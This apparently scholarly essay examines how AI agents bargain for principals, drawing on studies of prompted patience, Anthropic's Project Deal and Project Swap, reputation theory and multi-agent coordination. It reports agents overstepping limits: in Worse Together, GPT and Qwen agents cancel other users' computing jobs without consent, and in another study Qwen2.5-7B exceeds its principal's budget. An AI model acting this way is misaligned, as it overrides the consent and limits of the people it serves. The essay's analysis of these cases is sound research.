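For *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The goods cost the seller 30 per unit and the buyer could resell them for 60. Only the buyer knew whether its customers wanted about 80 units or about 40.

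In most of the experiments, each agent's prompt also stated both sides' patience as a number between 0 and 1. This number works like the discount factor in the 2011 tournament, except that a deal loses value with each extra round. It loses 10% per round with a patience of 0.9 and 60% with a patience of 0.4.

In the 2,160 negotiations of the core experiment, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time but needed 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice the 1.25 rounds that ideal bargainers would have needed. The strongest model from each company took the longest, at 3.25 rounds, but their deals realised 98.9% of the possible surplus before any deduction for delay. The weakest models took 2.75 rounds and realised 91.0%. The strong models probably used some of the extra rounds to find a better contract.

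Delay costs a real principal money through, for example, spoiling stock or an idle production line. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, while a manager's approval may take days, so the number of rounds is a poor measure of how long the principal waits. Liang and Xu therefore separate the principal's real patience, which it can't easily change, from the patience it writes into the prompt, which it can set to anything.

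Economic theory suggests that the prompted number should matter a lot. In a classic model by Ariel Rubinstein (1982), two sides take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, and each knows how patient the other is. If *d*₁ is the patience of the side that makes the first offer and *d*₂ is the patience of the other, the first side gets a share of

(1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

If both have a patience of 0.9, the first side gets 53%. If its own patience falls to 0.7, it gets 27%.

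Prompted patience was the main influence on how the agents divided the surplus, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could explain. The models' capability, the buyer's level of demand and who proposed first accounted for the other 10%.

The 90% may overstate the prompt's power, because the comparison left out which company made the model. When both sides ran on the same model, the buyer averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. The experiment also varied patience over a very wide range, so a principal choosing between patience values of 0.85 and 0.9 would see a much smaller effect.

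Patience and firmness are distinct, but an agent that loses little by waiting has less reason to accept a poor offer. Making an agent more patient is therefore one plausible way to make it firmer.

### Which number to write

Liang and Xu then varied one side's prompted patience between 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 while keeping the counterpart's at 0.9. For each model, they calculated which setting would earn the principal the most, given the principal's real patience. The table shows how many of the nine models did best on average with each setting.

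| Real patience | Role | Understate it | State it truthfully | Overstate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Seller | 0 | 9 | Not tested |
| 0.9 | Buyer | 5 | 4 | Not tested |
| 0.7 | Seller | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Sellers did best with the true number when delay cost little, but most gained by exaggerating their patience when it cost more. Both results may reflect the same rule, that sellers do best with the highest patience available. The true number in the first row was also the highest one tested, so the rule held in 16 of the 18 cases.

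No such rule holds for buyers. When delay reduced payoffs only slightly, GPT-5.2 and the three Google models did best with their principals' true patience, but the other five did better by appearing less patient. GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more with a patience of 0.7 than with 0.9, and GPT-5-mini earned 234 more. These gains are large, since the entire surplus was only about 2,160 when demand was high and 960 when it was low.

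Rubinstein's model predicts the opposite, and it isn't clear why these buyers gained. Less patient buyers settled slightly sooner, after 3.09 rounds instead of 3.39, but with a real patience of 0.9, that saves only about 3% of a deal's value. It also mattered who proposed first. When the seller did, buyers did best with a patience setting of 0.7, whether their demand was high or low. A company that assumed a higher setting always makes a buyer stronger would have chosen the wrong setting for several of these models.

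If a principal with a real patience of 0.9 had picked the best setting for each situation, it would have gained an average of 75 as a buyer and 18 as a seller. Both figures are probably too high, because each setting had only 15 runs per situation, and picking the best of three noisy averages afterwards shows a gain even when the settings are equally good. Statistical tests confirmed that the settings led to different earnings, so chance can't explain all of the gain.

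Two features of the experiment limit what a company can conclude from it. The counterpart's setting never changed, whereas a real counterpart's principal could adjust its own agent in response. Both agents also saw both patience figures, so a seller that overstated its patience misled the buyer as well as instructing its own agent, and the buyer had no reason to doubt the figure. In an ordinary negotiation, the buyer wouldn't see the seller's prompt. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when patience is hidden, so some or all of the effect could come from the counterpart's reaction to the figure.

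### Asking for aggression in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which real people instructed their agents in their own words. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agents should bargain. Some asked their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. The agents then traded with one another for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

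The researchers also ran three other versions of the market with the same people. In two of the four versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

To find out whether instructions mattered, the researchers had Claude read the interviews and judge which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers who asked for it weren't significantly more likely to sell an item. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured how much of the gap between the asking price and the minimum price a seller captured. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay significantly less.

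The adjustment for asking prices may hide part of the effect. If the aggressive sellers owned better things, the adjustment was right. But an opening demand is part of how firmly a seller bargains, so if they asked more for similar goods, some of the $6 came from firmness. In that case, the sellers gained by giving their agents higher asking prices rather than by telling them to be aggressive.

The choice of model made a clearer difference. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

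The experiment was too imprecise to rule out an effect of instructions. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error of roughly $4 in either direction, so aggression could have saved buyers about $3, more than they saved by having Opus. The experiment measured the model's effect more precisely because the same person often had Opus in one market and Haiku in another. Each person gave only one set of instructions, so comparing instructions also means comparing different people with different goods.

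Anthropic doubts that the agents were ignoring their instructions, citing one that stayed in character throughout after a participant told it to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy. But following an instruction about tone doesn't show that an agent will follow one about concessions. In one negotiation, that agent offered $55 for a bike listed at $75 and then accepted $65, halfway between the two.

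### The book swap

A second Anthropic experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), varied the agents' instructions directly. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. According to Colliander's Swedish news report *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), 201 people took part. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half were also to make sure that everyone got a book they liked.

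The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus helped six times as much. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, so this result is less likely than the one from Project Deal to be due to too little data.

The instructions changed how some agents behaved, so the principal had some control over its agent's conduct, even though that conduct had little effect on the outcome. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) that some of the cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their lists so that every agent could bring one home.

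One reason may be that the agents didn't know their principals well enough for ruthlessness to help much. When an agent ranked one book above another, its principal agreed only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An agent that holds out for the book it ranks higher, and gets it, therefore helps its principal 61% of the time and hurts them 39% of the time. If the gains and losses are equally large, holding out helps the principal only 22% as much, on average, as it would if the agent knew their taste perfectly. The true figure is probably higher, since agents are more likely to misrank books that a person likes about equally. Anthropic also found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about people, and much less because of how they traded.

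### Why the studies disagree

The supply-contract experiment made it easy for the instruction to matter, because the patience number had an exact meaning, both agents knew it, and neither had anyone else to deal with. In Project Deal, by contrast, an agent could take "negotiate hard" as advice about its opening price, its concessions or only its manner, and the other agents never saw the instruction.

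Firmness is also less useful in an open market. A seller that holds out for too much loses the buyer to someone else, and competition among buyers may get the seller a good price without holding out. One Opus agent in Project Deal asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65.

The style a principal describes to its agent can still affect results, as Vaccaro and colleagues found with warmth in the MIT competition. That competition had far more negotiations than Project Deal, so smaller effects could show up in its results. Its agents also had to set aside what they knew about negotiation, whereas an ordinary company's agent would probably rely more on habits from training.

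Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) also found that people's instructions matter. They kept the model the same and varied who wrote the prompts. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the agents inherited and amplified differences between their principals. Anthropic notes that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies both affected how well the agents did, and acknowledges that this is somewhat in tension with its own result.

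A prompt can affect an agent in ways its writer did not intend, which makes the findings easier to reconcile. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a law firm's summary of an academic study, describes buyers' agents that were told to get the best possible deal. Those with a high budget quickly accepted any offer within it. On average, people with high budgets paid 10% more for the same products than people with low budgets. The buyers had meant the budget only as a limit, but it also made their agents bargain less firmly.

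Stating a lower budget is not safe on its own. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, never exceeded a high budget but exceeded a low one 20.2% of the time, so a lower budget would also have to be enforced outside the model.

Liang and Xu found another accidental influence when they limited agents to exchanging numerical offers without messages. GPT-5-mini buyers then got 51.3% of the surplus instead of 41.9%. With two of Google's models, the same change shifted results in the sellers' favour. A company that turned off messages to save money could make its agent tougher or softer without meaning to.

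### When the model's default decides

If instructions have weak or unpredictable effects, a principal chooses much of its agent's firmness when it chooses a model. The differences between providers in the supply-contract experiment persisted when Liang and Xu removed patience from the prompts, and again when they removed messages. A strong model does not necessarily bargain hard. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to the other companies' best models, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. Firmness was probably not the only cause of this gap, because the models also differed in how they reasoned about offers.

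Principals may not notice that a default is costing them money. In Project Deal, 28 people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. They ranked what they had bought and sold in each market without knowing which model had represented them. Seventeen preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. People also rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral.

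These ratings don't prove that people failed to notice a bad price, since someone who gets a lamp they love may reasonably not care about paying $2 more. But an extra $2 per lamp would matter to a firm buying thousands, and satisfaction ratings would be a poor way for the firm to detect either that difference or that an updated model had started bargaining less firmly.

Unnoticed differences could also widen inequality. Colliander reports Michelle Vaccaro's view that strong agents could help people bargain well who could never afford a representative, but could widen the gaps if they go mainly to the people with the most resources. Imas and colleagues' results suggest that giving everyone the same model wouldn't remove the problem, because some people would still write better instructions.

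Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents with human intermediaries such as American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients. Brokers and advisers also have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their clients. The agents in the book swap often misjudged people's tastes, so testing an agent's understanding may matter more to an individual user than testing its bargaining skill.

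A company can set the opening price and the size of each concession in ordinary software, and leave the language model to write the messages. Where it relies on instructions to the model, it can test several versions in the same simulated negotiations and see whether the offers change as intended. Liang and Xu recommend testing the specific pair of models expected to negotiate, because results between copies of one model don't carry over reliably to negotiations between different models. A new model on either side is a reason to repeat the tests, even if the instructions stay the same.

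## Reputation for toughness across many negotiations

A company that tests its agent in simulated negotiations can find the setting that earns the most per deal, but that setting can also affect later deals, because real counterparts may remember how the agent behaved or hear about it from others. An agent that refuses a worthwhile offer loses the surplus from that deal, but it may recover the loss if later counterparts ask for less. Schelling's house buyer needed a binding bet to make his limit believable, but a buyer who deals with many sellers might be able to rely on his record instead.

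### Why refusing a worthwhile deal can pay

Suppose a company buys parts from 100 suppliers, one after another. Each supplier can ask for the usual price or a higher one, and the company can accept or refuse the higher price. Every supplier knows what happened to the ones before it. The table shows what each side gains, with the supplier's gain measured against a sale at the usual price.

| Outcome | Company | Supplier |
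|---|---|---|
| Usual price | $2,000 | $0 |
| Higher price, company accepts | $0 | $500 |
| Higher price, company refuses | −$1,000 | −$500 |

Suppose a company bargains with 100 suppliers in turn, and each can ask for a high price. The company will accept the last supplier's high price because there are no later suppliers to discourage. Everyone can work this out, so refusing the 99th supplier won't influence the 100th, and the company will accept there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier supplier, so all 100 ask for the higher price. Yet it seems obvious that the company should refuse the first few high prices to discourage the rest. The economist Reinhard Selten, who described a chain of shops fighting off new rivals, called this conflict the chain-store paradox.

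*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a small doubt about the company's preferences changes the result. Suppose the suppliers think there is a 10% chance that the company prefers refusing, perhaps because its managers hate being pressured. An ordinary company, which would rather accept, now has a reason to refuse, because accepting once would prove that it is ordinary. With 50 suppliers still to come, a refusal costs it $1,000 and protects about $94,000.

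A supplier who is *n*th from the end will ask for the usual price as long as the doubt is greater than

*b*^*n*,

where *b* is 1/2 in this example, the $500 gain from success divided by the $1,000 gap between success and failure. A doubt of 10% is more than 1/16 but less than 1/8, so the first 97 suppliers ask for the usual price. An ordinary company earns $194,000 from them instead of nothing, without having to refuse anyone. The third supplier from the end asks for the higher price. An ordinary company accepts two times in three, which proves that it is ordinary, so the last two suppliers ask for the higher price as well. If it refuses, the doubt rises to 25%, and the next supplier could go either way. On average, the company earns nothing more from the last three.

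Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by assuming that rivals suspect the firm follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. They found that a reputation is worth more the longer the firm expects to use it and the more it cares about the future. In their version, some rivals enter the market even when they are sure of a fight, so the firm has to fight them. Similarly, a company protecting a reputation for tough purchasing would lose every deal with a supplier whose costs have risen and who can't sell at the usual price.

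*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) proves a more general theorem. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once but see everything that happened before. If the opponents think there is any chance that this player always uses the strategy it would most like to commit to, and the player is patient enough, then in every Nash equilibrium it earns almost as much as if it could commit.

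The theorem needs adjusting when one side moves first, as in most bargaining, because different strategies can then produce the same record. For example, if no supplier ever asks for the higher price, nobody sees how the company would respond.

### What a reputation depends on

A reputation for toughness requires counterparts to see how a party bargained in the past, and in business they often can't. Contracts are usually confidential, and failed negotiations leave even less of a public trace. A supplier may hear roughly what a buyer paid last year without learning which offers the buyer refused.

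The record also has to stay attached to the same party. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI agent markets, argues that reputation may fail to discipline an agent whose owner can easily drop its identity and create another. One owner could also run several identities at once. A tough bargainer would be tempted to keep an identity with a record of refusals and abandon one with a record of giving in. Counterparts who know this should suspect that a newcomer with no record gave in under another identity.

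Finally, the counterparts must have no reputations of their own to protect. Kreps and Wilson also analysed a firm that repeatedly faces one rival, with each side unsure how tough the other is. The result resembles a price war, in which each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, even when both are almost certain to lose money in the short run.

### When both sides may be stubborn

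Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, applied this idea to bargaining. Two parties divide a surplus, and each has a small chance of being a stubborn type that never accepts less than its opening demand. An ordinary party can pretend to be stubborn. If it lowers its demand, it reveals that it is ordinary, and when offers are frequent it can then do no better than accept the other side's demand. Each therefore waits for the other to give in.

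Suppose both demand 0.6, so whoever gives in gets 0.4, and a deal loses value at a rate of 10% a month. Waiting costs a party 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a month. If the other side gives in, the party that waited gains an extra 0.2. An ordinary party is indifferent between waiting and giving in when the other side gives in at a rate of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 a month. In general, if both demand a share *a* and the discount rate is *r*, each gives in at the rate

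*r*(1 − *a*)/(2*a* − 1).

Giving in immediately earns 0.4, and waiting is worth the same on average, so each ordinary party expects 0.4 from the whole contest. Together they expect 0.8, which means that delay destroys a fifth of the surplus. Larger demands destroy more:

| Both demand | Each expects | Surplus lost to delay | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 10% | 1.1 months |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 2.5 months |
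| 0.7 | 0.3 | 40% | 6.7 months |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 60% | 15 months |

An impasse rate would show almost none of this loss. If 1% of parties are stubborn, only one pair in 10,000 never agrees. Making stubborn parties rarer doesn't reduce the loss, so long as they are equally rare on both sides and all make the same demand.

Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested the theory in the laboratory by introducing stubborn types into bargaining between people. The participants imitated the stubborn types, as the theory predicts. But they made aggressive demands more often, and held out longer, than it predicts, so people's losses may be larger than those in the table.

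### One agent in millions of negotiations

An AI model can benefit much more than a person from a reputation. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025), a paper on AI agents in labour markets, points out that an agent's owner can copy it to do many jobs at once, and treats the agent as having one reputation across all of them.

Suppose an ordinary deal earns a principal $50, and a pushy counterpart can demand terms that leave the principal $40. If the agent always gives in, every counterpart will push and the principal will earn $40 per deal. If the agent always refuses, and 5% of counterparts keep pushing until the deal fails, the principal will earn $47.50 on average. Refusing earns more than giving in as long as fewer than 20% of counterparts keep pushing.

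But the reputation takes time to build. If the first 1,000 counterparts all push before it spreads, refusing them costs $40,000, and it takes about 5,300 more deals at the higher earnings to recover that money. A model that handles a million deals will make enough of them to recover the loss, unlike a family selling a car.

Counterparts also don't need to wait for a track record, because they can often buy access to the same model, guess at its instructions and run the negotiation thousands of times in private. This makes bluffing much harder. The ordinary company in the chain-store example profits from the suppliers' doubt, which testing could remove. A model that really does refuse poor offers would benefit, because counterparts could discover this without any real deal failing. These tests reveal a model's habits more reliably than a particular principal's limit, which the counterpart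 still can't see.

Some evidence suggests that agents can learn a counterpart's habits and profit from them. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle over the same kind of item 20 times in a row. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash simply saw the history of their earlier negotiations, they mostly did no better in the last five than in the first five. The researchers then built an agent that used the history to imitate its opponent. Before each move, it drafted five replies, played each one out against the imitation, and sent the one that led to the best result.

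This agent did better than the plain model as a buyer and a seller. It still did well as a buyer when the seller's cost changed every time, so it had learned how the seller bargained, not just one price. Without such a tool, a counterpart may be unable to exploit what it knows, as Cosentino and colleagues found with agents that knew each other's priorities.

A habit of conceding late is probably the easiest to exploit. Hiding the deadline protects a schedule based on the clock, but it doesn't help much if counterparts can discover the timing by testing the model in private. Varying the timing at random would make the concession harder to wait for, but a patient counterpart would still get it eventually, so a tighter walk-away point is safer.

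### Whose reputation it is

A refusal can build a reputation for the principal, the model or the company that sells the model, and they don't all benefit in the same way.

A supermarket chain that buys from the same suppliers every year has a clear interest in its own reputation for toughness. It bears the loss when it refuses a deal, and it also benefits when suppliers expect it to be tough in later negotiations. The chain keeps its name when it changes the AI model that bargains for it, although suppliers may wonder whether the new agent will behave like the old one.

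Everyone who uses a model shares its reputation. If an agent refuses to sell someone's sofa for a $40 gain to discourage pushy buyers, the seller loses the $40 and later users get most of the benefit. The agent has sacrificed the seller's interests for those of strangers. The opposite problem arises when each user can tell the agent to give in. Each gains $40 by doing so, and the damage to the model's reputation falls mainly on others.

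Vendors have a separate interest in their agents' reputation. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* notes that models already have reputations based on benchmarks and word of mouth, so a vendor might win customers by being known for tough agents. But if its model represents buyers and sellers equally often, much of what it wins for one customer comes from another, and both lose when tough bargaining delays a deal. To avoid favoring one customer over another, the vendor could have its agents accept any worthwhile final offer by default and let principals with repeat business choose a tougher policy.

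### How language models react to a record

A tough reputation can also make counterparts less willing to deal. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents negotiate over 20 projects in a row. Each deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent in each group secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Some of the honest agents had instructions to bargain hard. After each project, the agents scored how much they trusted one another and carried only those scores into the next negotiation.

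In the main comparison, which covered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, agents often rejected offers that were good enough for them because of who made them. They accepted 46% to 58% of such offers from proposers they trusted, but only 19% to 42% from proposers they distrusted. The distrusted proposer was usually the saboteur. But when Gemini scored trust with a fixed set of measures, only 27% to 30% of the votes on distrusted proposers' offers were on the saboteur's offers, and most of the rest were on offers from honest hard bargainers. Agents lost trust under these measures when they cast deciding votes against a deal or rejected offers that most others accepted, and hard bargainers also do both.

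The agents knew that one member of the group might be a saboteur, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be in an ordinary sale. Still, the result shows that a record of refusals can be ambiguous. A counterpart may decide to ask for less, or it may decide that negotiating is a waste of time.

Models can also misread a record of cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026), a test of language models in games where players can cooperate or exploit each other, found that showing models other players' histories was much less effective at sustaining cooperation than having them play repeatedly with the same partner. The models cooperated less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no history.

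*SODE* (2026) gives some support for toughness. In its experiments, models generally cooperated more with partners who had better public scores. But when a model's own behaviour no longer affected its reputation, it tended to exploit highly trustworthy partners. An agent known for being accommodating might therefore attract more counterparts but get worse terms from them. However, these games tested cooperation, and none of the three studies measured whether agents with a record of refusing offers get better prices later.

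### Deterrence when both sides have reputations

The case for deterrence is strongest when only one side has a reputation. In Abreu and Gul's setting, if only the buyer might be stubborn and the parties can make offers frequently, an ordinary buyer who demands 0.6 gets it almost immediately and the seller gets 0.4. If the seller is equally likely to be stubborn and also demands 0.6, each side expects 0.4. The seller's reputation therefore lowers the buyer's expected share by 0.2 without raising the seller's. Levin (2006) explains, in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, that neither side wants to reveal that it is ordinary because that would amount to admitting defeat.

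Each side still has a reason to seem more stubborn than the other. If the chance of being stubborn is 5% for the buyer and 1% for the seller, the seller gives in at once 80% of the time, and an ordinary buyer expects 0.56. If the seller's chance then rises to 5% as well, the buyer falls back to 0.4 and the seller still expects 0.4.

AI agents could make this kind of contest more common. A shop used to face thousands of customers who each bargained once and had no reputation. If those customers all use the same model, the shop in effect faces one long-lived opponent. That could protect customers from a shop with a tough agent, but it also turns many one-sided contests into two-sided ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly warns that AI agents' ability to make believable commitments could help people trust each other but could also enable extortion and brinkmanship.

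A reputation for a moderate demand causes much less damage. Suppose one party demands 0.5 and the other 0.6, and 1% of the parties making each demand are stubborn. The party demanding 0.6 loses more by waiting, because it would get 0.5 by giving in, while the other party would get only 0.4. It gives in immediately about 60% of the time. The moderate party expects 0.46 and the other 0.5, both more than the 0.4 each would expect if both demanded 0.6. Abreu and Gul also showed that if there are stubborn types with many different demands, delay disappears as those types become rare, and two equally patient parties split the surplus equally.

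This favours a model known for holding out for roughly half the surplus over one known for demanding more. But Abreu and Gul assume that both sides know how large the surplus is. In practice, an agent that insists on half must estimate the counterpart's reservation value, and if it overestimates how much the counterpart can concede, it will refuse deals that the counterpart can't improve. An agent with a reputation to protect would find that mistake harder to correct, because lowering its demand for a supplier with high costs would encourage other suppliers to claim high costs too.

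## Costs that fall on others: private and social optimum

A principal that refuses a deal to protect its reputation weighs its own loss now against its own gains later, but the refusal may also hurt other people. If a hospital's purchasing agent and a drug supplier's agent fail to agree, some patients go without the drug. This is a spillover cost, a loss that an impasse causes for people outside the negotiation.

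In *Do Strikes Kill?*, Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner (2012) used hospital records from New York State to measure how nurses' strikes affect patients. Among patients admitted during a strike, deaths in hospital were 18.3% higher and readmissions within 30 days were 5.7% higher. These patients were about as ill as usual and received about as much treatment, so the most likely explanation is worse care. The patients affected had no say in when the two sides settled. These results don't show that either side was too firm, since a strike may win staffing or pay that benefits later patients.

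### Adding outsiders to the one-offer example

In the one-offer example, a delegate that demands a share *x* of the surplus fails with probability *x* and earns its principal *x*(1 − *x*) on average. Suppose each impasse also costs outsiders *E*, as a fraction of the surplus. The principal and the outsiders together can then expect

*x*(1 − *x*) − *Ex*.

The slope, 1 − 2*x* − *E*, is zero when

*x* = (1 − *E*)/2.

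If *E* is 0.2, the best demand falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In the factory sale, suppose the seller's other offer comes from a company that would close the factory, costing nearby businesses 3.6 million euros, a fifth of the 18 million at stake. The delegate should then ask for 19.2 million instead of 21 million. On average, the lower demand saves the businesses 360,000 euros and costs the seller only 180,000, because the earnings curve is nearly flat between the two demands.

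This calculation still leaves out the counterpart's gain. If *m* is the counterpart's true reservation value, counterparts who accept gain (1 − *x*)/2 on average. A share 1 − *x* of counterparts accept, so a counterpart's expected gain is (1 − *x*)²/2. The table shows everyone's average result when *E* is 0.2.

| Demand *x* | Principal | Outsiders | Counterpart | Principal and outsiders | All three |
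|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.275 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

If the counterpart's gain counts as much as the principal's, the best demand is 0, whether or not outsiders are affected. Any higher demand loses some deals, and the extra money it brings in from the remaining deals is only a transfer from the counterpart to the principal.

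### Why a delegate shouldn't give everything away

A demand of 0 in the factory sale means asking for 12 million euros, the seller's floor. The buyer would gain 9 million on average and the seller would gain nothing. Their combined gain is as high as it can be, but that total doesn't reflect any right the seller may have, as the owner, to profit from the factory. If owners could never profit from selling factories, fewer people would build them.

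The calculation treats buyers and sellers alike. If the buyer's delegate made the single offer and counted both sides' gains equally, it would offer its full limit of 30 million. Two delegates who reasoned this way would each try to give the money to the other, and they couldn't use the sum of their gains to choose a price.

The example also treats the counterpart's behaviour as fixed. A counterpart that knows the delegate cares about its gains has a reason to claim hardship, and one that deals with the delegate regularly will learn to wait for a better offer.

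A counterpart can similarly exploit a delegate's concern for outsiders. When the demand falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the outsiders gain 0.02 on average, but the counterpart gains 0.055. A counterpart that can make an impasse more harmful to outsiders will therefore get better terms. For instance, a drug supplier might delay talks until a hospital's stocks run low. Once *E* reaches 1, a delegate that counts outsiders' losses in full will demand nothing.

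### How every principal can lose by hiring a tougher agent

Private and shared interests can also diverge when there are no outsiders. *Disputing Through Agents* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1994) illustrates this with two people who ask a judge to divide $100. Each can hand over all the evidence or hide the unfavourable part. Hiding it forces the other side to spend $15 to uncover some of it. The table shows what one party ends up with.

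| | Other side discloses | Other side hides |
|---|---|---|
| Party discloses | $50 | $15 |
| Party hides | $70 | $35 |

Hiding earns a party $20 more whatever the other side does, but if both hide, each gets $35 instead of the $50 they would get if both were open. In the earlier game between firm and flexible delegates, being firm stopped being an advantage once enough others were firm. Here combative behaviour is an advantage against every opponent, so nothing limits its spread.

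A client who expects this will want a lawyer who hides evidence well. Employment disputes offer some evidence that opposing lawyers can cancel each other out, so that both sides pay for representation without changing the result. According to Gilson and Mnookin, Block and Stieber found that arbitrators' awards in employee grievances were no different when both sides had attorneys than when neither did.

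Gilson and Mnookin argue that lawyers can also help opposing clients cooperate. Two people who will probably never sue each other again have no reason to build trust, but a lawyer handles many cases and can earn a reputation for cooperating. Suppose each client must name a lawyer before the case begins. A client can safely choose a cooperative lawyer, because if the other side picks a combative one, the client can switch to a combative one too. Once both have cooperative lawyers, each client can expect $50.

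For this to work, changing lawyers later must be expensive for clients. It usually is, because they would have to pay a new lawyer to learn the case. The lawyer's reputation must also be worth more than anything a client would pay for a betrayal. Finally, somebody must notice the betrayal, and the opposing lawyer often can, even when nobody could prove it in court.

The arrangement can fail if an important client threatens to leave unless the lawyer turns combative, or if the two lawyers quietly prolong the case and collect more fees. Gilson and Mnookin found cooperative patterns among some elite family lawyers in California, while commercial litigators had a reputation for becoming more adversarial.

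AI agents meet some of these conditions better than they meet others. A vendor with millions of users has more to lose from a bad reputation than almost any lawyer. But an agent's instructions are hard to check, whereas a lawyer's name appears on the first page of a complaint. An agent is also much easier to replace than a lawyer. A vendor that charges by the message would also have a lawyer's incentive to prolong the dispute.

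AI may already be making it harder for human lawyers to settle cases. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that clients who consult AI have unrealistic expectations about their claims and second-guess their lawyers more often.

### When everyone has their own agent

Separate agents can also produce poor results for a group even when they don't bargain hard. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared teams in which each simulated user had their own agent with teams in which a single coordinator agent served everyone. The users' requests competed for something they shared: a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking, depending on the environment.

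The groups did worse with separate agents in all four environments, even when the agents could message one another. In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The table shows results for the other three environments, with those for the budget and the code queue given as percentages of the best possible value. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one.

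| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Poor coordination seems to explain more of the gap than tough bargaining does. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the relevant request, but it could see that message when it committed to the order in only 47% to 67% of cases. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs, while simply retrying fixed 45.5%.

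In the clinic, the agents may have been too accommodating. The calendar was full, so an urgent patient could be seen that day only if an agent moved a routine appointment. Opus 5 agents that missed a deadline had often booked a later day instead. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent instructions that included insisting on a same-day visit. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. Success also required a new appointment for the displaced patient, so the firmer agents didn't simply move the harm to somebody else.

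Even unwelcome pushiness was sometimes associated with better results. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent, and runs with this interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. But the total score counted only the value of finished work, so it ignored any right the other users had to their share of the budget.

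An agreed order of priority helped in the code queue. When all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and a lead agent dropped the last item, separate agents achieved 97% of the best possible value with both models, more than the coordinator had. Colleagues can accept a release manager's ranking because they work for the same organisation, but a buyer and a seller from different companies usually have nobody with that authority over both.

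### Who should decide how firm an agent is

The principal has the strongest claim to set the walk-away point and the targets, because it owns what is at stake and usually knows its limits best. There is also a good case for making the agent loyal to the principal alone. The counterpart can send its own delegate, and a principal can't easily tell when its agent is giving away some of the principal's money for the sake of others. An agent is a poor judge of what strangers deserve, since it hears about their needs mainly from people who want concessions.

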